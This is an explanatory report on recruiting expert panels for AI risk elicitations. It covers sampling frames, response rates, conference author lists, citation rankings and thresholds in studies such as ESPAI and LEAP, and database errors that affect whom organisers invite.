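# Recruiting expert panelists for AI risk elicitations

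## Deciding whom the panel should represent

An AI risk elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgments, usually probabilities, from selected people about harms that AI could cause and the technical progress that could lead to them. Organisers use it when they cannot calculate a rate from past cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the nuclear power industry's use of the same approach as a precedent for its own use of experts. Because the answers are the data, a different set of people can produce a different result, so organisers have to decide early whom the panel should represent.

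The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016 among authors at leading AI venues. A typical question from it begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also covers permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this wording in autumn 2023, and 47% of them gave at least a 10% chance.

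The 2023 edition of the ESPAI survey had 2,778 respondents. Each saw only some of the questions and answered once, without discussion. A panel of ten to fifty people works differently. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs of a risk model over two rounds, following the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess and their reasons, then revises after seeing what the others thought. A ransomware model, for example, has ten factors and five capability levels, so each expert has to make fifty such estimates, and the whole process takes weeks or months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* also keeps the same experts throughout, because estimating one input helps them estimate the next. Few experts will agree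 to that much work, which is one reason these panels stay small.

A large panel can still revise its answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, 214 of whom finished all three rounds. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. But reading a histogram and a page of comments probably brings out less of what each person knows than having nine people argue about a ransomware model.

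### Two purposes

Some organisers want to report what a community believes, so they need a sample that resembles it, including members who have never thought much about the subject. Others want to gather the knowledge needed to answer a question. They need panelists who together have all the relevant skills, whether or not those panelists are typical of any community.

The same fact about a panel can be a strength for one purpose and a weakness for another. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Grace and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that the survey did not mainly attract people with a cause. An organiser who wanted the best available estimate of extinction risk would find it worrying. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and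 not in forecasting.

A question about AI and biology shows how widely the choice of whom to invite can vary. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if large language models reached certain capabilities. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

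For a panel meant to supply expert knowledge, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists three kinds of panelist: biosecurity experts who can judge how a model's test scores translate into real help for an attacker, biological-weapons experts who can tell a realistic threat from an unrealistic one, and people who work in biodefence. A panel meant to report what biologists think would instead need a random draw from a broad list of biologists. Most of them would know little about weapons or language models, but that wouldn't matter because the finding would be about biologists.

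Williams and colleagues recruited a panel much closer to the second list. The Forecasting Research Institute, which conducted the study, wrote in its summary memo that participants included faculty of top-ranked molecular biology labs, members of an engineering-biology consortium, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the participants, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory work only.

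The panel seems to have been weakest in its knowledge of AI. Most participants thought that no model would match the virologists until after 2030, yet the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already could in April 2025. Machine-learning researchers might not have caught the mistake, since the study's 22 generalist forecasters made it too. The 1.5% estimate still holds, because the experts gave it on the assumption that the capability had arrived. But anyone who relied on the panel's dates would have kept using the 0.3% estimate.

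*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, tests more directly whether the choice of panelists affects the forecast, because it compares three groups' answers to the same question. The nonprofit Active Site was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the rest also had language models from summer 2025. Thirty superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% did, while the median forecast was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters, with the biosecurity experts in between.

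The groups were small and none of the differences between them reached conventional statistical significance, although the ordering held in more than three quarters of random redraws of the answers. An organiser who had invited only virologists would still have published a number two and a half times as high as one who had invited only superforecasters. Virologists do belong on such panels because they know which steps of a protocol tend to fail, but predicting how novices will do in a trial is a different skill.

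### Who counts as an AI risk expert

No licence or register identifies AI risk experts, so every organiser has to define who counts as one. Saeri and colleagues required either two years in a relevant role, for instance at an AI lab, a government agency or a policy think tank, or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. ESPAI 2023 required a recent publication at one of six AI venues. A think-tank analyst with ten years' experience meets only the first definition, while a doctoral student with a single paper on image recognition probably meets only the second.

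In many fields, people's track records eventually show who the experts are, but the AI outcomes that matter most have not occurred. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where panelists can check their intuitions against decades of breach reports and catalogued software flaws. No comparable database exists for biological attacks, and none can exist for human extinction. Superforecasters have measured track records, but mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon.

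The relevant knowledge is also spread across several professions. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work and where they fail, security specialists know how attackers behave, biologists know what is hard to do in a laboratory, economists study how technologies spread, and policy researchers know how governments are likely to respond. Saeri and colleagues dealt with this by letting participants declare their areas of expertise among 24 kinds of risk and having them rate probability and severity only in those areas. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They acknowledge a drawback of this approach, which is that people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it.

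The choice of whom a panel represents can change its estimate substantially. Grace and colleagues report results from a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked for the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among general existential-risk experts. The last figure is more than twelve times the first, though it comes from a very small group of 15 people.

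On questions about the pace of AI progress the choice seems to matter less, at least among professions.

### Three studies that recur

The evidence for that last point comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They answer a survey roughly every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. Differences between the four expert groups were small and rarely significant.

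For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (also NBER working paper 35046), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff and AI policy researchers between October 2025 and February 2026. They chose these groups for their "complementary forms of expertise", so they were recruiting for knowledge. They were primarily interested in the economists.

ESPAI, the third, asks directly about extinction and other severe harms. LEAP and the economic-effects study ask mostly about AI progress and its economic consequences, such as the share of working hours in which people will use generative AI, or GDP growth in 2050. This report uses these two as evidence about recruitment because their organisers describe in unusual detail how they found people. Their forecasts provide little information about how likely a catastrophe is.

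### From target population to panelists

Recruitment narrows in stages, and a different error can enter at each one.

Recruitment starts with the target population, meaning everyone whose judgment the organisers want the panel to reflect or draw on. Organisers can go wrong here by defining that population badly. LEAP targets experts whom "policymakers would be most inclined to consult". This is sensible for a project meant to inform policymakers, but it favours prominent experts. If policymakers habitually overlook some group with useful knowledge, LEAP would overlook it too, even if perfectly executed.

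After choosing a target population, organisers need a sampling frame, the list of names from which they draw invitations. Coverage error occurs when the frame omits members of the target population or includes people outside it. ESPAI's frame omits researchers who work on AI but don't publish at its chosen venues, presumably including many people at companies. Grace and colleagues expanded the frame from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. This is reassuring about the four added venues, but it is not evidence about people who publish at none of the six.

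Sampling frames also include people outside the target population. In the economic-effects study, 147 experts completed the survey, but Karger and colleagues kept 121. They excluded the rest, roughly one in six, for not meeting the study's population criteria.

The invitation list consists of the people in the frame whom the organisers contact. If they contact everyone, this step adds no error. If they draw at random, the list will differ from the frame by chance, which is sampling error. Any other rule can introduce selection bias. For example, Karger and colleagues worked down their lists of published economists in order of citations, adjusted for the age of the papers, a method that favours well-known economists.

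Panelists are the people who accept an invitation and answer at least once. Only 15% of the people ESPAI contacted in 2023 took part, so its results have nonresponse bias if the other 85% think differently. A panel that is surveyed repeatedly can also lose members between waves. LEAP received 23% fewer expert responses in its second wave than in its first, but only 4% fewer in its third than in its second.

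Organisers can partly correct for the last stages by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, but weighting cannot recover the views of people who were never in the sampling frame. Murphy and colleagues weight their responses this way. They specify that their panel is "representative" only in the sense that the weights make respondents resemble the initial sampling frame, which held 1,773 names before they widened it to 4,013 to get enough answers.

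### Probability and non-probability samples

In a probability sample, every person in the sampling frame has a known, nonzero chance of being invited, which justifies calculating a margin of error. If 25 randomly drawn people all answer and half of them agree with a statement, the 95% margin is about 20 percentage points either way. With 1,321 people, it is under 3. A small panel therefore can't be used to measure a community's opinion precisely, however well its organisers draw it. The margin covers only chance error, so a large survey with poor coverage can have a small margin and still be inaccurate.

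In a non-probability sample, people's chances of being selected are unknown, or some people have no chance at all. The nine cybersecurity experts were a convenience sample, meaning people the organisers could easily reach. Saeri and colleagues combined direct invitations with referrals, professional networks and a public form through which experts could nominate themselves, and it is unknown how many people saw the form but didn't respond. Most panels combine probability and non-probability sampling. For the most part, LEAP invited everyone who met its criteria, which Murphy and colleagues class as non-probability sampling, but it drew at random from some of its largest sources, such as industry and policy staff.

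When a panel is meant to supply knowledge, choosing members at random can work worse than choosing them for their expertise. If one person in ten on a long list understands biological weapons, a random panel of ten will include no such person about 35% of the time. An organiser who needs that knowledge has to seek out someone who has it, but can then no longer calculate a margin of error.

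## Drawing names from conference author lists

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and anyone can look up who wrote the accepted papers. An organiser can therefore build a sampling frame of AI researchers by choosing venues and a year and listing everyone who published there, without asking anybody who the experts are. ESPAI works this way, and its 2023 round is a good example because Grace and colleagues published a count for nearly every step.

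### The procedure

The organiser first chooses the venues and years. Grace and colleagues took everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues. Three are the leading machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Two more, AAAI and IJCAI, are conferences on AI in general, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods notes that people often consider them "tier 1.5". The sixth is the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). Choosing the venues takes most of the judgement, since the later steps are close to clerical work. Using a single year misses researchers who published nothing in it, while going back five years brings in many addresses that no longer work and people who have left the field.

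Next, the organiser collects the names and removes duplicates. Someone with papers at three venues appears three times, perhaps once with a middle initial. Unless the organiser merges these entries, prolific authors get several invitations, and several chances of selection in a random draw. Merging too freely combines different researchers who share a name, a particular risk with common Chinese and Korean names written in the Latin alphabet. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names.

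Recruiters then need an address for each name. Grace and colleagues searched the papers, other AI-related publications and other sources, and found addresses for 20,066 people, or 92% of the names.

If the list is longer than the organiser needs, they can draw a random sample from it. ESPAI's 2022 round went to a randomly selected half of the authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because the organisers had to share the addresses equally with a different survey. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could. To decide how many names to draw, an organiser can divide the number of respondents they want by the response rate they expect. At a rate of 10% to 15%, getting 300 respondents takes 2,000 to 3,000 invitations. Drawing the sample before looking for addresses is probably better, because the organiser can then search harder for each person and miss fewer people.

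The last step is to send the invitations. Grace and colleagues announced the survey in advance, then emailed each author a private link. They offered payment and described the topic only vaguely. Of the 20,066 messages, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 2,778 answered at least one question.

### One survey, several response rates

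A response rate depends on which of these counts goes in the denominator.

| Denominator | People | Share who responded (2,778) |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | 12.7% |
| Addresses found | 20,066 | 13.8% |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 15.0% |

Grace and colleagues report the 15% figure, which is the right one for judging how well the invitation worked because it excludes people who never received it. The 12.7% figure is more informative about how much of the sampling frame the respondents cover. Roughly 3,300 authors never received an invitation because the organisers found no address or the address no longer worked. These authors are unlikely to be a random selection. University addresses often stop working when students graduate, so the missing authors may well include many recent graduates, some of whom would have gone to work at AI companies.

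The response rate also depends on who counts as a respondent. Of the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, 2,650 finished the survey, and those who finished represent 14.4% of working addresses. Of those who opened the survey, 85% went on to answer, and presenting that figure as the response rate would make participation look much higher.

These differences are small compared with those between surveys. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors in which 524 of 2,652 people (20%) took part. In a 2022 survey of authors at computational-linguistics conferences, 327 people took part out of a target population of 6,323 (5%). Organisers who use author lists should therefore plan for a wide range of participation rates.

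AI Impacts answers the complaint that ESPAI's response rate is low by citing an analysis of 199 surveys from 2003. The median response rate was 26%, but surveys with larger invitation lists tended to have lower rates, and one sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. This evidence is rather old, but it is a fair defence of the organisers' competence. It doesn't show whether the people who didn't answer would have agreed with those who did, which Grace and colleagues had to test separately.

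### Changing the venues between rounds

Keeping the same venues when repeating a survey reduces the risk that answers change only because different people were asked. ESPAI's organisers accepted that risk in 2023, when they added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR to the original NeurIPS and ICML. They reached more than three times as many people as in 2022, from a wider range of specialties.

The results also changed a lot that year. One of the survey's main questions is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. If authors at the four added venues expected faster progress than other respondents, some of that 13-year shift would come from the change in who was surveyed rather than from changed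 opinions.

Respondents from the original two venues answered similarly to the full sample, which is evidence against this. But that evidence is a little weakened by the overlap between the two groups, since people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the full sample, as Grace and colleagues report. If respondents from the original venues gave an average date of 2050 and all the others gave 2040, the full-sample average would be about 2046, and the ten-year gap would appear as a four-year gap. Even so, a difference between venues large enough to produce most of a 13-year shift would have been hard to miss.

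The organisers used the same six venues for the next round, which they ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts reports 1,580 respondents and calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, gives the recruitment figures. The organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and then removed the people they had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580. Participation fell from 2023, for which the usually quoted rate is 15%. If the 19,874 addresses include ones that bounced, the comparable 2023 rate is 13.8%.

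People invited by mistake sent 472 responses, almost a quarter of the total. Organisers can easily identify ineligible people among those who answer, but not among the thousands who don't. The response rate among eligible researchers was about 10% if the whole invitation list had the same share of ineligible people as the responses, but closer to 8% if nearly all the non-respondents were eligible. An organiser can reduce this uncertainty by checking a random sample of addresses by hand before sending any invitations.

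Keeping the venues fixed made the newest results easier to interpret. The median answer to the general question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042. A change of venues can't explain either shift, but a change in who publishes at those venues or the lower response rate could.

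Author lists are also always somewhat out of date. The 2024 round drew on papers from 2023, and its results appeared almost two years after the survey closed. By then, a researcher who entered the field in 2024 could have been publishing for more than two years without a chance to take part.

### LEAP's use of review scores

LEAP's organisers used author lists for a narrower purpose, to add younger researchers to the highly cited computer scientists they were already inviting. According to Murphy and colleagues, the organisers ranked accepted NeurIPS and ICLR papers by how favourably reviewers had judged them, then invited the first author of each of the best-reviewed papers. If they couldn't find contact details for the first author, they moved on to the next one. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and is often a doctoral student.

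Reviewers at these conferences rate each paper and also state how confident they are in their rating. Murphy and colleagues multiplied the two numbers for each reviewer, added up the products, and divided by the number of reviews raised to the power of 0.9:

score = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + r_N c_N) / N^0.9

Here r is a reviewer's rating, c is that reviewer's confidence, and N is the number of reviews. The exponent on N is slightly less than 1, which favours papers with more reviews. An exponent of 1 would give a plain average.

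Suppose one paper has three reviews, with ratings of 8, 8 and 6 and confidence scores of 4, 3 and 4. Multiplying each rating by its confidence score gives 32, 24 and 24, which add up to 80. Dividing 80 by 3^0.9, or about 2.69, gives the paper a score of 29.8. A second paper has the same three reviews and a fourth, with a rating of 8 and a confidence score of 3. Its products add up to 104, and dividing by 4^0.9, or about 3.48, gives a score of 29.9. The second paper has a lower average product, 26 against 26.7, but ranks just ahead because of the extra review.

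Under the formula, confidence also raises a paper's score whether or not the reviewer liked the paper. A rating of 6 with a confidence of 5 adds 30 points, while a rating of 8 with a confidence of 3 adds only 24, so a paper that reviewers confidently find decent can beat one they find very good but are less sure about. This probably favours familiar topics over unusual ones. Organisers could avoid the problem by dividing the total by the sum of the confidence scores, which would give a weighted average of the ratings.

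Murphy and colleagues ranked papers separately for each conference and year, so that papers scored by more generous reviewers wouldn't dominate the list. They took 40 authors from ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024, 20 from the year before, and 10 from each earlier year back to 2021. If the 40 applies to each conference, the total is 170 names before removing any duplicates. They excluded rejected papers and NeurIPS's separate tracks for datasets and journal articles. Of the 76 computer scientists who joined the panel, 23 had a top-rated paper at one of the two conferences.

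This frame is too small and selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. It suits LEAP because the project aims to recruit people policymakers might consult, and a search based only on citations would find few promising early-career researchers. But reviewers often disagree about papers, so luck must partly determine who ranks near the top.

### Advantages of a public rule

The main advantage of an author list is that outsiders can check it. A critic of ESPAI can look up the proceedings, see who was eligible and argue that the organisers should have chosen other venues. AI Impacts says it deliberately writes to every author it can contact, "rather than using less transparent judgments of expertise or organic spread".

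AI Impacts contrasts this with another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), which had 53% more respondents. AI Impacts objects that O'Donovan and colleagues selected the survey population themselves in a way that wasn't transparent, got responses from only 4% of those they contacted, and apparently excluded a fifth of completed surveys. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge of a rival survey, and its own 2024 round discarded a slightly larger share of responses. But its point about transparency is sound, because readers who don't know how organisers chose whom to invite can't tell which opinions the choice favoured.

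Author lists also reach people the organisers have never met, whereas recruiting through contacts can skew a sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes interviews about the dangers of AI that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. That may be fine for a series of interviews, but it makes the sample unsuitable for estimating how common such worries are.

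This reach changes the results partly because forecasts differ by region. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Organisers who relied mainly on North American contacts would therefore tend to get later dates. An author list automatically includes researchers in Asia who publish at the chosen venues, although they still have to respond to the survey.

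The method isn't perfectly repeatable. Two teams that start from the same proceedings should get nearly the same names, but they may find different addresses. AI Impacts says its process for contacting people has varied in many small ways between rounds.

### Objections to author lists

Conference author lists contain many junior people. A student who ran some of the experiments for a single paper counts as much as the professor who founded the laboratory, and a paper with thirty authors adds thirty names. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability that ESPAI respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, so leaving out junior people would hardly have changed that result. The problem is more serious for a small panel meant to supply knowledge, since a few inexperienced people could make up much of the group. Organisers can invite only first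 authors, as LEAP did, or require several papers.

A more serious problem is that the list misses company researchers. According to Portfolio, the organisers of ESPAI's 2024 round think that people at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies have published less and less at the six venues. The list therefore increasingly misses the people who know most about the newest systems. In the 2023 round, the median estimate for extinction-level outcomes was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents. That is mildly reassuring, but the industry respondents were all people who still published, and those whose employers keep their work secret might think differently.

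Conference author lists miss researchers who don't publish at conferences, and adding more conferences won't solve this. Murphy and colleagues instead used lists of people who had contributed to AI models. They identified 20 leading AI laboratories based on their models' performance and the computing power used in training, then looked up the contributors to each laboratory's most recent models. Where a technical paper listed core contributors separately, they chose those. They aimed for 220 names but found 209, because some companies don't publicly list enough of the people involved. This approach works only as long as companies credit their staff by name.

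Conference lists also select people for their skill at AI research rather than their knowledge of its dangers, and these people may share an outlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who doubt that AI will amount to much are presumably less likely to make a career of it, and so are people who think it is too dangerous to build. The first group would lower the estimate of extinction risk and the second would raise it, so it is hard to say whether the absence of both makes the estimate too high or too low.

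AI Impacts gives two reasons for surveying authors even if they are unreliable forecasters. The first is that people have often assumed or asserted that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows this is false. The second is that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

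The first reason is convincing, and because it is a claim about what a whole community thinks, only an author list or something like it could support it. The second is weaker, because an organiser could also consult people who know more about the danger in question. The respondents' guesses also don't seem very stable. In the 2023 survey, the date for a 50% chance of automation was 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and says that doing more dedicated analysis would often be better than acting on the exact numbers.

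## Ranking by citations and setting thresholds

Organisers who want prominent experts rather than everyone who has published can count how often other papers cite each person's work. They can then rank everyone by citations and invite the top 100 or 200. This settles the length of the list, but the standard depends on who else is in the database. Alternatively, they can set a threshold, such as 300 citations, and admit everyone who passes it. The standard is then clear, but anywhere from 50 to 5,000 people might meet it.

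Rankings and thresholds are sensitive to different citation errors. If a database lists a professor with 9,000 citations instead of 8,000, the professor may move up a ranking but passes a threshold of 300 either way. Errors change who passes a threshold mainly among people close to it. Overcounts distort a ranking most, because they push people toward the top, and the people at the top get invited.

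### The 100 most-cited authors in 2013

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe an early poll that used a plain citation ranking to choose one of its four groups. In May 2013 they took the top 100 authors in AI by all-time citations from the now-defunct Microsoft Academic Search. They removed authors who had died, added the next names to bring the list back to 100, and searched the web for email addresses.

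One of the other three groups had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Another had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. The third was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. Everyone estimated when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

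| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

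Someone who belonged to two groups counts in both, so fewer than 170 people actually answered.

The most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe a third of the probability that the AGI attendees did. Their eminence probably isn't the reason, since the Greek researchers, whom Müller and Bostrom chose without looking at citations, gave a similar answer. But each of those two groups gave fewer than 30 answers, so the poll could easily have missed a moderate difference between them. The combined figures mostly reflect who was keenest to answer, with AGI attendees supplying 42% of the answers and the most-cited authors 17%. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the average probability of catastrophe from 18% to 14%.

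Counting citations from all years favours people with long careers, and Müller and Bostrom describe their top 100 as senior and older than the average academic. The list also dates from just before deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems, became dominant in the field. It was a good record of who had shaped AI until then, but it may have missed many of the researchers behind that shift.

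### LEAP's two lists of computer scientists

LEAP's organisers, Murphy and colleagues, reduced the advantage of seniority by making two lists from the same OpenAlex data. OpenAlex is a free database of scholarly works. They selected papers published in 2012 or later on any of 42 topics related to AI and computer vision. They dropped papers with fewer than 30 citations, divided each remaining paper's citations by its age in years, and added up the results for each author.

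Dividing citations by a paper's age puts old and new papers on the same scale. A paper with 600 citations after 3 years and one with 2,000 after 10 years both score 200 a year, though the older one has more than three times as many citations. Dividing by age can inflate the scores of very new papers, so Murphy and colleagues treat every paper as at least six months old. A paper with 30 citations in its first month then scores 60 a year instead of 360.

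The adjustment corrects for the age of papers but not the length of careers. Someone with 40 papers that each gain 20 citations a year scores 800, while a newcomer with 5 papers that each gain 100 a year scores 500. Each coauthor also seems to get full credit for a paper, which helps people who work in large teams.

This is why the organisers needed the second list. For the first, they took the 200 authors with the most citations, without adjusting for age. They then removed those people and grouped the rest by years since their first publication: up to 6 for early-career authors, 7 to 12 for mid-career authors, and 13 or more for senior ones. They pooled the early- and mid-career authors and took the top 100 by adjusted citations. Mid-career authors probably filled most of these places, since they had been publishing for up to twice as long. Taking 50 from each group would have prevented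 that.

The organisers later extended the first list to 250 names and the second to 200, and added the top 75 senior authors. The median person on the citation lists had 137,732 citations, among the 68% for whom Murphy and colleagues had data. The median computer scientist on the panel had far fewer, about 7,100, and only 10 of the panel's 76 computer scientists were among the 200 most-cited authors.

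### Topics that don't belong

One of the 42 topics is "Machine Learning for Mineral Prospectivity Mapping", which is about predicting where to find ore. Others cover solar radiation forecasting and earthquake warnings. According to a copy of OpenAlex's record in GeoKB, a geoscience knowledge base, the mineral topic belongs to the subfield "Artificial Intelligence" and the field "Computer Science", although its keywords include "Geochemical Anomalies" and "Lithological Mapping".

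The cause is how OpenAlex builds its categories. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) explains that a model gives each paper up to three of 4,516 topics. A language model assigns every topic to a single field, and human annotators check the result. A topic in which geologists use machine learning therefore has to count as either geology or computer science. The first choice of the model that assigns topics to papers is right 53% of the time on average, and the right topic is among its top three 73% of the time.

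Murphy and colleagues accepted a paper if any of its three topics was on their list. Given those accuracy figures, this rule catches many relevant papers they would otherwise have missed, but it also includes papers for which AI was only the third-best description.

The stray topics do little harm to a list of the 200 most-cited authors, since very few people who map mineral deposits have 100,000 citations. They would do much more harm if an organiser used the same 42 topics and admitted everyone with 300 citations, because many geologists and solar-energy researchers would then qualify as AI experts.

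Omissions are a bigger problem for a risk elicitation. None of the 42 topics is named after AI safety or governance, and the closest is probably "Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning Models", which covers inputs designed to fool a system. Researchers who study AI's dangers appear on the list only if they also have highly cited papers on something else. Yet in its ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP asked panelists how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

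Searching for the missing specialists by category can also miss some of them. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, gives the example of an article on regulating animal cruelty in China whose topic labels don't mention law. An organiser looking for legal scholars who work on AI could miss people in the same way, because the database might label their papers with the subject of the law but not with law itself.

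Categories also change between databases. *Comparison of metadata with relevance for bibliometrics* (2022) compared papers' broad subject labels in Microsoft Academic Graph, now retired, and its successor, OpenAlex. Overall, about 77% of the labels carried over, but the share was 88% in computer science, 68% in economics and only 24% in engineering. OpenAlex has since replaced those labels with topics, so an organiser who reran an old search today could get a different list even if nobody had published anything new.

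### Thresholds for economists

LEAP found economists through Research Papers in Economics (RePEc), a database of economics papers. The papers carry subject codes from the *Journal of Economic Literature*, which authors usually choose. Murphy and colleagues searched under the code for the effects and spread of technological change, looking for papers that mentioned AI in the title, abstract or keywords. They ranked the authors by age-adjusted citations and selected everyone in the top 300 with public contact details. A broader search on innovation and growth added another 57 people. The organisers had meant to invite 50 and attribute the extra seven to a clerical error.

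Few economists study AI, so being in the top 300 doesn't imply much prominence. The organisers therefore kept only people who had at least 400 citations or belonged to one of RePEc's top 50 institutions. This threshold removed about 12 of the 335 people. It offered some protection against odd entries in the list, but almost all the selection came from the ranking.

The economic-effects study relied more on thresholds. Karger and colleagues required every economist to have a PhD in economics or a related field and to work as an economist for an organisation based in an OECD country. Those who studied AI, or growth and technology, also needed 300 total citations or a post at one of RePEc's top 100 institutions. Well-known economists needed 1,000 citations or a post at one of the same institutions.

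These thresholds use total citations and don't adjust for career length. An economist whose work gains 50 citations a year reaches 300 after six years, and one who gains 20 a year takes fifteen. The institutional alternative helps new researchers only at prestigious institutions. A recent graduate with 10 citations qualifies at a top-100 department, while a finance ministry economist with 250 doesn't, unless the ministry is in the ranking.

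Citations alone couldn't establish that someone studied the economics of AI, so Karger and colleagues also required at least one publication analysing AI's economic effects. They didn't count papers that only used machine learning as a research tool. This avoids a problem with OpenAlex's AI category, which includes geologists who apply machine learning in their work. But someone has to check each person's publications, and the pools contained thousands of names.

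### Automated screening

The organisers had an AI agent with web search do most of this screening. It looked up each person and judged whether they met the criteria. They used it on the lower half of each citation ranking and on staff at the top 100 institutions, among other pools. They did not screen the upper halves, presumably because leading authors in a field seemed likely to qualify.

Karger and colleagues report that the first version of the system used an older model in a poor software setup. They made manual spot checks but say it might not have picked out exactly the people who met the criteria. After collecting the forecasts, they used an improved version, together with data gathered by people, to decide whose answers to keep. They kept 69 of the 90 economists who had completed the survey.

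Screening again at the end removes ineligible people who got through the first time, but it can't recover eligible people who were rejected earlier, because they were never invited. Late exclusions are also expensive. The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts at least $500 each, so the 26 economists and other experts whose answers the organisers dropped would have cost at least $13,000.

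Deciding on exclusions after the forecasts are in also creates an opportunity for bias. Organisers can guard against this by fixing the criteria beforehand and hiding the forecasts from whoever applies the criteria. To estimate how many eligible people a screen rejects, they can check a random sample of its rejections by hand. If 5 out of 50 sampled people are eligible and the screen rejected 1,000 in total, about 100 of those 1,000 were probably eligible.

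### One name, several people

Ambiguous names cause errors in citation databases, as they do in author lists, and these errors change people's citation counts. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), which deals with Chinese names, points out that merging several people into one profile inflates citation counts, while splitting one person across several profiles divides that person's citations. It adds that scholars with the most ambiguous names are affected most.

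*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives an extreme example of a profile that merges several researchers. An OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" had 19,030 publications, more than one a day for fifty years. Its h-index was 254, meaning that 254 of the papers had at least 254 citations each. The median h-index on LEAP's citation lists was 55. A merged profile like this would top a ranking, and an organiser who didn't notice the error would invite one of the Xiaohong Chens more or less at random.

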